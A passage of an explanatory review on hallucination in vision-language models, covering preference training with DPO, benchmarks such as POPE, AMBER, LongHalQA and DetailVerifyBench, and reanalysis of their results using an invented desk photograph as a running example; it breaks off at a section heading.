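# Preference training and hallucination tests with long descriptions and conversations in vision-language models

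## Hallucination tests and preference training: the background

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Such models describe photographs, answer questions about them and hold conversations about them, but they often state things that the image does not show, an error called hallucination. Since 2023 a common remedy has been preference training, in which developers fine-tune the model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Studies of this remedy mostly count the errors in descriptions that the model itself writes. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the training also helps a model spot errors in someone else's text, especially in a long description or a conversation.

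### From image and text to an answer

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, divide a vision-language model into three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. The aligning network converts these into the format of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of text (tokens). In the original LLaVA, an open model from 2023 whose successors appear throughout this literature, a single linear layer does this conversion. The language model then receives the converted image and the prompt as one sequence and writes its answer token by token.

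In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the probability of the next token as $p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}; \theta)$. Here $v$ is the image, $q$ is the text of the prompt (including any earlier conversation or paragraph to be checked), $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Each token of the answer depends on the tokens before it as well as on the image, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

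Take an invented photograph of a desk with an open laptop, a blue mug and a lamp. There is no computer mouse. A tester can use it in three ways:

- As a yes-or-no question: "Is there a mouse in the image?" The right answer is "No".
- As a multiple-choice question: the prompt contains the sentence "A laptop stands open on a desk, with a mouse beside it and a blue mug behind", and asks what is wrong with it. The options are (A) nothing, (B) there is no mouse, (C) the mug is red, (D) the laptop is closed. The right answer is B.
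- As a caption: the prompt is "Describe this image", and a model that writes the sentence about the mouse has hallucinated.

The mouse is a likely mistake because, as Li and colleagues found, models tend to invent objects that are common in their training data or that usually appear with the objects in the photograph. For four early models, about half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most common types in COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects.

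Some definitions of hallucination are broader than others. Li and colleagues count only hallucinated objects. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support, and *HalluScope* (2026) adds conflicts with the surrounding text and with world knowledge. The difference matters when the prompt contains a conversation. Suppose an earlier turn mentions a mouse on the desk, but the photograph shows none. "There is no mouse" then conflicts with the text, and "the mouse is black" conflicts with the photograph. Tests of image understanding need the narrower definition, text that does not match the image. By that definition, only the second statement is an error. A caption that omits a lamp in the photograph is incomplete, which *COPO* (2025) treats separately from hallucination.

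### Two abilities and two kinds of length

The yes-or-no question and the multiple-choice question test discrimination, the ability to judge whether a given text matches the image and, in multiple-choice form, to pick the right reason. The caption tests generation, the ability to keep errors out of one's own text. Length is a separate matter, because either the prompt or the answer can be long:

| Task with the desk photograph | Prompt | Answer | Ability |
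|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a mouse?" | short | one word | discrimination |
| Find the error in a paragraph or conversation about the desk | long | one letter | discrimination |
| "Describe the image in detail" | short | long | generation |
| Answer a new question after ten turns about the desk | long | short or long | generation |

Papers on "long-form" hallucination often use the term for long answers to short prompts. Checking a paragraph is a different task, in which the model must compare many claims with the image, find the false one and ignore the plausible wording around it. Hallucination completion is a mixed form in which the model chooses from several continuations of a text the one that matches the image. The format is multiple choice, but the decision resembles the one a model makes while writing.

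### The common measures

Li and colleagues introduced POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. Each of 500 photographs has six questions, three about objects it contains and three about objects it lacks. The absent objects are either random, the most frequent in the dataset ("popular"), or those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph ("adversarial").

CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares the objects a caption names with the image's labels. One version measures the share of named objects that are wrong, and the other measures the share of sentences that contain a wrong object (later papers use whole captions). The caption with the mouse names a laptop, a desk, a mouse and a mug. One of these four objects is wrong, so the caption scores 25% on the first version.

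*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added a measure of coverage, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions. The desk caption covers three of four, omitting the lamp. If it were shortened to "a laptop on a desk", it would have no wrong objects but only 50% coverage, so the two numbers should be reported together. AMBER also has a discriminative part, with yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and whether two objects touch.

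MMHal-Bench contains 96 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers by comparing them with a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 agreed with human judgement in 94% of cases. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the text annotations are incomplete, and used human judges instead.

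All four measures use short prompts. POPE and half of AMBER test discrimination on single short questions, and the rest test generation. Testing with long input requires separate benchmarks, such as LongHalQA, whose multiple-choice questions are about long descriptions and conversations.

### The yes ratio

The yes ratio is the share of yes-or-no questions that a model answers with "yes". The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of its "yes" answers are correct) with recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"), is 66.67. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original POPE study, got exactly this F1 score in the popular and adversarial settings. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that the yes ratio starts out high even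 when the model receives no image, which suggests that the tendency to answer "yes" comes from the language model.

A change in how readily a model answers "yes" can change its accuracy even if it reads the image no better. Suppose a tester asks about 50 present objects and 50 absent ones, and the model answers "yes" whenever its internal score for "yes" passes a cut-off. At first it answers "yes" for 49 of the present objects and 30 of the absent ones, so the yes ratio is 79% and the accuracy is 69%. If the cut-off is raised and the scores stay the same, the model might answer "yes" for only 41 present objects and 10 absent ones. The yes ratio then falls to 51%, and accuracy rises to 81% because 20 wrong answers become right while only 8 right answers become wrong.

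The choice of metric can hide or exaggerate a model's habit of answering "yes". POPE computes F1 with "yes" as the positive class, whereas AMBER computes it on the questions whose right answer is "no". The early model mPLUG-Owl, which answered "yes" to over 96% of POPE's questions, has an F1 of about 67 to 68 on POPE and 18.9 on AMBER. On multiple-choice tests, models can similarly favour one letter. It is therefore useful to compare a model's score with the constant-answer baseline, which is the score from giving the same answer to every question.

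### Why a gain in one ability need not reach the other

A question about a mouse directs the model to one object, whereas in a caption the model chooses what to mention, and common word patterns suggest objects that would fit the scene. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. They had it caption 500 COCO images, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. After they deleted the objects for which it now answered "no", the share of captions with an error fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of wrong objects from 14.3% to 9.3%. These figures imply that the model answered "no" for somewhat more than a third of the invented objects. The test is also generous, because every question concerned an absent object, so a bias towards answering "no" would have improved the results.

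Across models, accuracy in free descriptions is only weakly related to accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eleven models by the errors in their free descriptions and again by POPE. The rank correlation was 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Extending POPE to every labelled object type in every image raised it to 0.4. The earlier POPE paper, by Li and colleagues, found close agreement between answers and captions within single models. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects it denied when asked, and InstructBLIP's mentioned none of 1,303. But InstructBLIP's captions in that paper's CHAIR tests averaged about eight words, which leaves little room for an invented object. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since a model's answers and captions can both be wrong.

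Preference training can also improve a model's captions without improving its answers to yes-or-no questions, because the model can reduce caption errors by naming fewer things, which doesn't help it answer the questions. After three rounds of training by Chen and colleagues, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with object errors fell from 49.0% to 27.6%, while its POPE score rose from 85.87 to 86.22. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 49.6% to 45.7%, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 72.2% to 75.8%, so some of the gain carried over. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports much larger gains on both parts of AMBER, with F1 on the questions rising from 74.7 to 85.2 and the share of faulty descriptions falling from 36.4% to 10.3%.

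Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For POVID, another preference-trained version of LLaVA, Chen and colleagues list caption errors of 33.6% and an AMBER accuracy of 71.9%. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 48.1% and 82.9% for the same model. POVID therefore looks good at captions and mediocre at questions in the first paper, and the reverse in the second. Only scores taken before and after training in the same set-up are much use for judging what the training did.

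### How preference training works

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Developers usually sample two answers from the model and have a person or another model pick the better one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the older way to use the pairs, which has two steps. First, the developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Its loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Second, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its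 answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution of the reinforcement learning problem ties the reward to the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt it cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

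$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model near that copy. For a vision-language model, $x$ contains both the image and the text. Training minimises the average of $L$ over all pairs.

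Take the desk again, with the prompt "Describe this image". The preferred answer is "A laptop and a blue mug on a desk", the rejected one "A laptop and a mouse on a desk", and $\beta$ is 0.1. The natural logarithms of the probabilities (invented, like the photograph) are:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −10 |
| Model in training | −11 | −13 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |

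The reference model gave the wrong caption about 7.4 times ($e^2$) the probability of the right one, and the new model reverses those odds. The expression in the brackets is 0.1 × (1 − (−3)) = 0.4. Since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, the loss is about 0.51. At the start, when the two models were identical, the expression was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The gradient gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, so this pair's weight has fallen to 0.40/0.50, or 80%, of its starting value. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, which has side effects.

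### What the loss compares

Both answers in a preference pair follow the same prompt. Training on the example above changes the probabilities of two captions, given a request for a caption. The loss does not include the probability of "No" after "Is there a mouse in the image?", because that question is a different prompt. This probability may still change, since the same parameters produce captions and yes-or-no answers, but the loss does not control how. To train discrimination directly, the data must include the question as a prompt, with "No" preferred and "Yes" rejected. For long input, the prompt must contain the whole paragraph or conversation, with the right option preferred and a wrong one rejected.

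DPO implicitly teaches the model to tell good captions from bad. The log-ratio of a caption's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one works as a score, and Yu and colleagues used it in RLAIF-V to pick the best of 32 sampled descriptions. The share of descriptions with object errors fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. However, ranking captions with this score is different from correctly answering a question about a caption in words.

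Sun and colleagues' experiments fit this account only in part. When they added 83,000 yes-or-no questions to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the POPE score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA rose from 76.0 to 82.0. Their later reinforcement learning also included 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with a penalty for wrong answers, but the POPE score fell from 82.7 to 81.5 while the average grade on MMHal-Bench rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Training on yes-or-no questions can therefore improve discrimination, but does not always do so.

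### From LLaVA-RLHF to current methods

The model from those experiments, LLaVA-RLHF, was the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations in each pair. The reward model also received captions of the image, to make it harder for the language model to earn a high score with an invented detail. The pairs came from the last turn of conversations, but the reinforcement learning used only the first question of each conversation. Sun and colleagues did this because the synthetic conversations already contained hallucinations, which they wanted to keep out of the prompt. The reinforcement learning therefore did not cover answers given after earlier turns, which a test with a conversation history examines.

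RLHF-V followed in December 2023. Annotators corrected the wrong passages in 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words, and a variant of DPO gave the corrected passages extra weight. The resulting model made object errors in 12.2% of detailed descriptions, against 50.5% for Muffin, the model whose answers the annotators had corrected. Some of that gain came from extra fine-tuning on human-labelled questions. Yu and colleagues did not evaluate RLHF-V on yes-or-no tests, because they thought these reflect long answers poorly, so they did not measure the effect on discrimination.

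In 2024 RLAIF-V replaced the annotators with an open model. It samples several answers to a prompt, splits each into single claims, asks the open model a yes-or-no question about each claim, and marks the answer with fewer rejected claims as preferred. Object errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and its accuracy on AMBER's questions rose from 73.5% to 76.8%.

Later work has varied both the loss and the data. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a 2025 survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, lists mDPO, which adds a term for the image to the loss, and HDPO, which builds some of its preference pairs around hallucinations in long contexts. By then, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL also included DPO as a training stage, and other groups had begun to apply the reinforcement learning recipe of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to images. In a 2026 method by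 Chen and colleagues, the model helps make its own preference pairs. The method searches through possible continuations of a description, sentence by sentence, and uses the model to check whether each sentence mentions an absent object. The training signal for generation comes partly from the model's own discrimination and partly from the dataset's object labels.

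## How models score on multiple-choice tests with long descriptions and conversations

LongHalQA, a benchmark from October 2024, uses 6,485 questions about images to test both discrimination and completion on long input. GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the texts, which come in three formats: sentences about particular objects (14 words on average), descriptions of whole images (130 words) and conversations between a user and an assistant (189 words). The developers tested ten models, ranging from two with 2 to 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Except in one check on free writing, the models read long input but answer with only a word or a letter.

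### How GPT-4V produced the questions

The developers used a four-step process:

1. GPT-4V writes a text about an image, with instructions to include only what it can determine with confidence. For a conversation it writes both sides, and the user's questions move from the general to the specific.
2. GPT-4V checks the text sentence by sentence and explains anything that does not match the image. A person can review this check, but the process does not require it.
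3. GPT-4V makes matching and faulty versions. If the check found errors, it writes a corrected text and up to three faulty ones, each of which keeps a single error. If the check found none, it plants one misleading error and leaves most of the text alone.
4. GPT-4V writes the answer options.

Every faulty text should therefore contain exactly one error. Some errors are GPT-4V's own mistakes and others are deliberate, but the published scores do not separate the two. The developers sort the errors into twelve types. Seven concern objects' existence, attributes, colour, state, number, location and relations to each other. The other five concern the meaning of text or signs, the environment, the background, the time of day and the weather.

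The published percentages imply 1,370 discrimination questions on sentences, 1,372 on descriptions and 1,604 on conversations. They also imply 869 completion questions on descriptions and 1,270 on conversations, for a total of 6,485 questions across both types.

### One question of each kind

Take the invented photograph of a desk again, with its open laptop, blue mug and lamp, and no mouse. In a scripted conversation, the user asks what is on the desk, and the assistant names the laptop, the mug and the lamp. The user then asks what lies beside the laptop, and the assistant answers that it is a black mouse. A discrimination question asks whether this conversation matches the image. In its binary form, the right answer is simply "No". In its multiple-choice form, the model sees four options:

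- (A) Yes, the conversation correctly describes the objects on the desk.
- (B) No, the mug is red.
- (C) No, there is no mouse beside the laptop.
- (D) No, the laptop is closed.

The right answer is C. A model that notices something wrong but picks B would get the binary question right and the multiple-choice question wrong. Each multiple-choice question has one "yes" option and three "no" options, and the "yes" option is right whenever the text matches the image.

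For a completion question, GPT-4V cuts a faulty text just before its wrong sentence. Suppose the text so far is "A laptop stands open on a wooden desk, next to a lamp". The model chooses how it should continue:

- (A) A mouse and a blue mug are beside the laptop.
- (B) A blue mug is beside the laptop.
- (C) A red mug is beside the laptop.
- (D) A pair of headphones hangs from the lamp.

Option A is the original wrong sentence, B is the corrected sentence and the right answer, C is the corrected sentence with a new error, and D is a different sentence with an error. Because A and C are both variants of B, a model that ignored the image and picked the option most like the others might do better than random guessing. The developers report no scores without the image, which would show how much this strategy helps.

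### Yes-or-no answers about long texts

On the binary questions, every model did worse on long texts than it would have by always answering "no". The table gives the accuracy of eight of the ten models and the share of faulty texts that each one caught by answering "no". All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy, sentences | Accuracy, descriptions | Accuracy, conversations | Caught, sentences | Caught, descriptions | Caught, conversations |
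|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 47.2 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 52.8 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.6 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 56 | 6 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 68.6 | 38.3 | 34.1 | 51 | 3 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.5 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 64.3 | 36.9 | 43.5 | 43 | 0 | 31 |
| MiniCPM-V2-2B | 59.7 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 36 | 0 | 11 |
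| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 | 36.6 | 33.8 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Fuyu-8B | 50.3 | 43.3 | 36.4 | 18 | 22 | 16 |

The developers published the accuracies. The constant-answer baselines and the last three columns follow from their other figures. Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the two models left out of the table, answered "yes" to every description and scored 36.66%, so that is the share of descriptions that match their images. For conversations, no model answered "yes" every time, but the share of matching texts $p$ can be worked out from a model's accuracy $a$, its yes ratio $r$ and its precision $s$:

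$$p = 1 - a - r + 2sr$$

Qwen2-VL-2B has $a = 0.4345$, $r = 0.6945$ and $s = 0.3205$ on conversations, which gives $p = 0.316$. The other models' figures give nearly the same value, except for those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The precision figure listed for that model is probably a misprint, since it would mean that 62% of the conversations match their images. The share of faulty texts that a model catches is $(a - sr)/(1 - p)$, since $sr$ is the share of all questions that it correctly answered with "yes".

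Nine of the ten models answered "yes" to at least 95.8% of the descriptions, although little more than a third of the descriptions match. GPT-4o caught 65% of the faulty sentences but only 3% of the faulty descriptions. This fall is hard to see from accuracy alone, because the share of matching texts also changes between formats. A model that always answered "yes" would score 47.2% on sentences and 36.7% on descriptions.

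The exception is Fuyu-8B, which has the highest accuracy on descriptions. It answered "no" to 22% of the faulty descriptions but also to 20% of the matching ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Its accuracy is higher only because it answers "no" more often on a test where "no" is usually right. Qwen2-VL-2B shows the same pattern on conversations, answering "no" to 31% of the faulty ones and 30% of the matching ones. GPT-4o did somewhat better on conversations, with 27% and 12%.

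Length is a plausible cause of the fall, but LongHalQA does not isolate it. No question puts the same error in both a short and a long text, and the kinds of error may differ between formats. Results also don't consistently worsen with length, since GPT-4o caught far more errors in the conversations than in the shorter descriptions. The wording of the question may also matter, because a model could take "match" to mean that the text is broadly right and reasonably answer "yes" to a paragraph with one wrong detail.

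### The same texts with four options

The multiple-choice results partly support that last explanation, because several models did much better once the options listed possible errors. All figures are percentages.

| | Discrimination, descriptions | Discrimination, conversations | Completion, descriptions | Completion, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
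| Always the "yes" option | 36.7 | 31.6 | n/a | n/a |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.9 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 53.6 | 56.0 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 49.4 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 41.2 | 31.5 | 43.6 |
| MiniCPM-V2-2B | 39.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.6 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.0 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
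| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.2 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 39.4 |
| Fuyu-8B | 23.5 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 24.1 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 60.9% on descriptions. Matching descriptions could account for at most 36.7 points, so at least 24.2 points came from faulty ones. Faulty descriptions make up 63.3% of the questions, so the model picked the right reason for at least 38% of them. In the binary form, it caught 3% of faulty descriptions. When the possible errors are named, the model has to check three or four claims instead of a whole paragraph. Naming them also makes clear that a single wrong detail counts as a mismatch.

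At the other end, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.17% on descriptions and 32.92% on conversations. A model that always chose the "yes" option would score 36.66% and 31.6%. The differences are 7 questions out of 1,372 and about 21 out of 1,604, roughly what sampling error alone could produce. Random guessing, at 25%, is the wrong baseline for this task because a model can beat it by about 12 points on descriptions without finding any errors.

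A breakdown of the multiple-choice discrimination scores by error type for six of the models shows that LLaVA-1.5-7B did mostly choose "yes". It gave the right reason for about 9% of the errors in object existence, attributes and colour, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen-VL-Chat was right on 10 to 13% of the errors in each of the seven object types. Most of both models' correct answers must come from texts without errors. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave the right reason for 33% of the invented objects and 40% of the wrong colours.

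This breakdown doesn't support the conclusion the developers draw from it, which is that errors in existence, attributes and colour are easiest for models because they are directly visible. LLaVA-1.6-7B did better on wrong locations (43%) and wrong environments (48%) than on invented objects, and LLaVA-1.5-13B had its lowest score on invented objects. The scores for the rarer types are also based on very few questions. Those for the time of day are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were only about 15 questions of this type.

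### Completion and free writing

Completion has no "yes" option, so 25% is a reasonable baseline for it, though a model may gain something by comparing the options. Qwen2-VL-72B did best, averaging 61.5% over the two formats. Fuyu-8B scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. All ten models did better on conversations than on descriptions, though for Fuyu-8B the difference was under a point. This may be because an unfinished conversation ends with a question that the continuation has to answer, which could make the relevant part of the image easier to find, but the developers did not test this.

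To test whether multiple-choice results predict what a model writes by itself, the developers had nine of the models freely continue 200 descriptions and 200 conversations, and GPT-4 judged the results. The two rankings agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the scores are less similar. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 36.1% in multiple choice to 52.5% in free writing, while MiniCPM-V2-2B went from 46.3% to 54.0%, so the gap between them shrank from about 10 points to 1.5. The gap could shrink because a model writing freely can avoid details it is unsure of, which it can't do when it must choose between four sentences. The correlation is high largely because the top two models and the bottom one kept their places. Among the six in between, LLaVA-1.6-7B moved up from third to first.

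### Step-by-step prompting

The developers also tried longer prompts. For discrimination, they told the model to think step by step, first analysing the image and then checking each sentence of the text against it. This lowered most models' scores in the multiple-choice form. LLaVA-1.6-34B lost 11.84 points, falling from 57.40% to 45.56%, and seven others lost between 0.1 and 4.9 points. GPT-4o gained 2.49 points and LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 0.52.

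The new prompt told models to check every sentence, but on binary questions about the longer texts, only the two strongest models improved. Qwen2-VL-72B gained 6.34 points and GPT-4o gained 3.38, which brought both to about 46%, still some 20 points below the score from always answering "no". If the models had simply misread "match" as "broadly match", the prompt should have helped more. Its limited effect suggests that most of them also struggled to check the sentences.

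Nine of the ten models improved on completion, by up to 3.3 points. The new completion prompt only told the model to pay attention to the image and avoid errors, so these gains are not evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps.

The developers think step-by-step prompts hurt larger language models less because these models understand long texts better. The gains of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B fit this view, but LLaVA-1.6-34B, the second-largest of the open models, lost the most. The developers' table also lists a 1.97-point gain for LLaVA-1.6-34B on short sentences, but the underlying scores show a loss of that size.

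*More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, a later paper on reasoning models, reports that longer chains of reasoning reduce a model's attention to the image and increase hallucination. That result is about long output, however, and the LongHalQA scores don't show how much reasoning the models wrote before they answered.

### Did reinforcement learning help the two small models?

LongHalQA's developers noticed that MiniCPM-V2-2B and Qwen2-VL-2B beat several larger models. They wrote that both models use reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination and took the scores as a sign that the method works. This is the only conclusion about preference training they draw from the benchmark, and both its premise and the comparison behind it have problems.

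According to *MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), MiniCPM-V2 went through RLHF-V, the training on human corrections. Object errors appeared in 14.5% of its descriptions, compared with 21.6% for version 1.0. These results are for text generated from short prompts. Version 2.0 also introduced high-resolution input, so the two versions differ in more than preference training.

There is little evidence that Qwen2-VL-2B had preference training. In *Qwen2-VL* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues describe training the vision encoder, then the whole model, and finally fine-tuning the language model on instructions. They describe no preference stage. The underlying language model may have had one, since the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO, one on a fixed set of preference pairs and one on fresh answers ranked by a reward model. But that training did not involve images,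 and the Qwen2-VL team does not specify whether it started from the version that had gone through it. The team did report using DPO with images for the successor model, in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which lists DPO on image-text and pure text data as the last phase of training.

The scores don't favour the two small models consistently either. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which the developers do not list among the models with reinforcement learning, is a useful comparison because its average score over all tasks (44.4%) falls between theirs (43.7% and 45.8%):

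| | MiniCPM-V2-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, multiple choice | 40.80 | 38.76 | 45.56 |
| Completion, multiple choice | 46.25 | 50.36 | 43.40 |
| Free continuation, judged by GPT-4 | 54.00 | 55.25 | 59.50 |

The small models lead only on multiple-choice completion. In the breakdown by error type, MiniCPM-V2-2B gave the right reason for 20% of invented objects and 17% of wrong colours, about half the rates of LLaVA-1.6-7B. The free-writing scores in the third row remove the support that completion seemed to give to the idea that preference training on a model's own answers improves writing and leaves discrimination alone. The first two rows fit that idea, but if it were right, the small models should also have done well when they wrote freely, and LLaVA-1.6-7B came out ahead there. With 400 texts, differences of four to six points could be chance, so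 the third row doesn't show that LLaVA-1.6-7B writes more accurately.

These models also differ in size, resolution and training data. Qwen2-VL processes images at any resolution and was pre-trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. MiniCPM-V2 accepts images of up to 1.8 million pixels. The LongHalQA developers point out that all the leading models support high-resolution images, which could also explain the same scores. Size clearly matters too, since Qwen2-VL-72B scored 16 points higher than the 2B model from the same series on multiple-choice discrimination and 11 points higher on completion.

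Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from another comparison across models. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, they tested recent models on 900 yes-or-no and 1,270 open-ended questions, mostly with short prompts. They argue that heavy reinforcement learning for helpfulness makes hallucination worse, because models learn to give fuller answers and to go along with misleading requests. One of their examples is Google's Gemini Pro, but they also found that its long answers inflate one of their measures, and that a claim-by-claim count puts it roughly level with GPT. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a DPO phase, hallucinated less in their test than its successor Qwen3-VL-8B (29.8% against 32.7%) and much less than the LLaVA-1.6 models (43.9% to 47.3%). As with LongHalQA, the models differ in too many ways for the scores to isolate the effect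 of preference training. That would require testing one model before and after the training.

### Newer models and real errors

There appear to be no published LongHalQA scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so its results describe an earlier generation of models. In the closest recent test, *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models were given captions averaging over 200 words and had to mark the exact words that were wrong. This is also discrimination with long input, but it is harder than multiple choice because the model gets no list of possible errors. The 1,000 images are screenshots, photographs of natural scenes, charts, film frames and posters.

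One version of the test uses real errors that human annotators found and corrected in captions written by Gemini 3 Pro. The other uses errors that a language model planted in the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then tried to find the planted errors without seeing the image. The researchers removed every error it found and repeated the process, so the remaining errors should be detectable only from the image.

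The scores below are F1 for finding the wrong tokens, where 1 is perfect.

| | Real errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Even strong models from early 2026 found few of the real errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 12% of the wrong tokens in the real captions and 66% in the altered ones. The researchers say this is because a planted error is a local change to a correct text, whereas a real one fits the rest of the caption because the same model wrote both. In one example, which is the same kind of mistake as the mouse on the desk, a caption of a Mac screenshot mentions the Safari browser icon, which usually sits in the row of icons at the bottom of the screen but was missing from this one. Most models didn't notice the error.

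Token-level scores also depend on how carefully a model follows the format, which requires it to copy the whole caption word for word and tag the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.09 even on planted errors, far below models of similar strength, so its score may reflect trouble with the format as much as poor perception.

These results suggest that LongHalQA may be too easy, because many of its errors are planted and its developers did not filter out those that a model could guess from the text alone. In DetailVerifyBench, two rounds of such filtering lowered GPT-5.2's score on planted errors from 0.63 to 0.43. However, models ranked similarly on real and planted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A test with planted errors can therefore still be useful for comparing models, even if it overstates how many errors they would catch in practice.

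### Limits of the texts and labels

GPT-4V also checked its own writing, so some texts that LongHalQA labels as matching may contain errors that it missed. A model that correctly answers "no" to such a text loses a point. Such errors might be common. DetailVerifyBench's annotators found mistakes in 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's captions of natural scenes and 90% of its captions of posters, and Gemini 3 Pro is a much newer model than GPT-4V. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage or a handicap because a closely related model wrote the texts. LongHalQA's developers suggest that GPT-4o scored well because it can correct its own kind of mistake, but they did not test this.

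Limiting each text to one error simplifies scoring but is unlike ordinary use. The captions in DetailVerifyBench contain 1.7 errors on average, and those of film frames about three. LongHalQA's texts are also short by current standards. An average conversation is 189 words long, or a few hundred tokens, while Qwen2-VL could already process videos of up to 16,384 tokens in 2024.

GPT-4V wrote both sides of the conversations in LongHalQA. The model under test evaluates a finished conversation that it took no part in, so it has no earlier answers of its own to stay consistent with. LongHalQA can therefore measure whether a model detects an error in someone else's conversation, but not whether an error in its own earlier turns would lead it to make more.

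## Experiments that change the conversation history

LongHalQA's scores don't show whether models fail because of length, earlier turns or errors in those turns. To separate these causes, other researchers have kept the image and final question fixed and changed only the earlier turns.

For the invented desk photograph, the final question could be "Is there a mouse in the image?" A tester can ask it alone, after an accurate description of the desk, after an unrelated exchange, or after a false description that mentions a mouse. If the unrelated exchange lowers accuracy, extra text is enough to cause mistakes. If only the false description lowers it, the cause is the error in that description. When a model answers "No" to the question alone but "Yes" after the false description, the first error has led to a second, which researchers call snowballing.

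### A false description before the question

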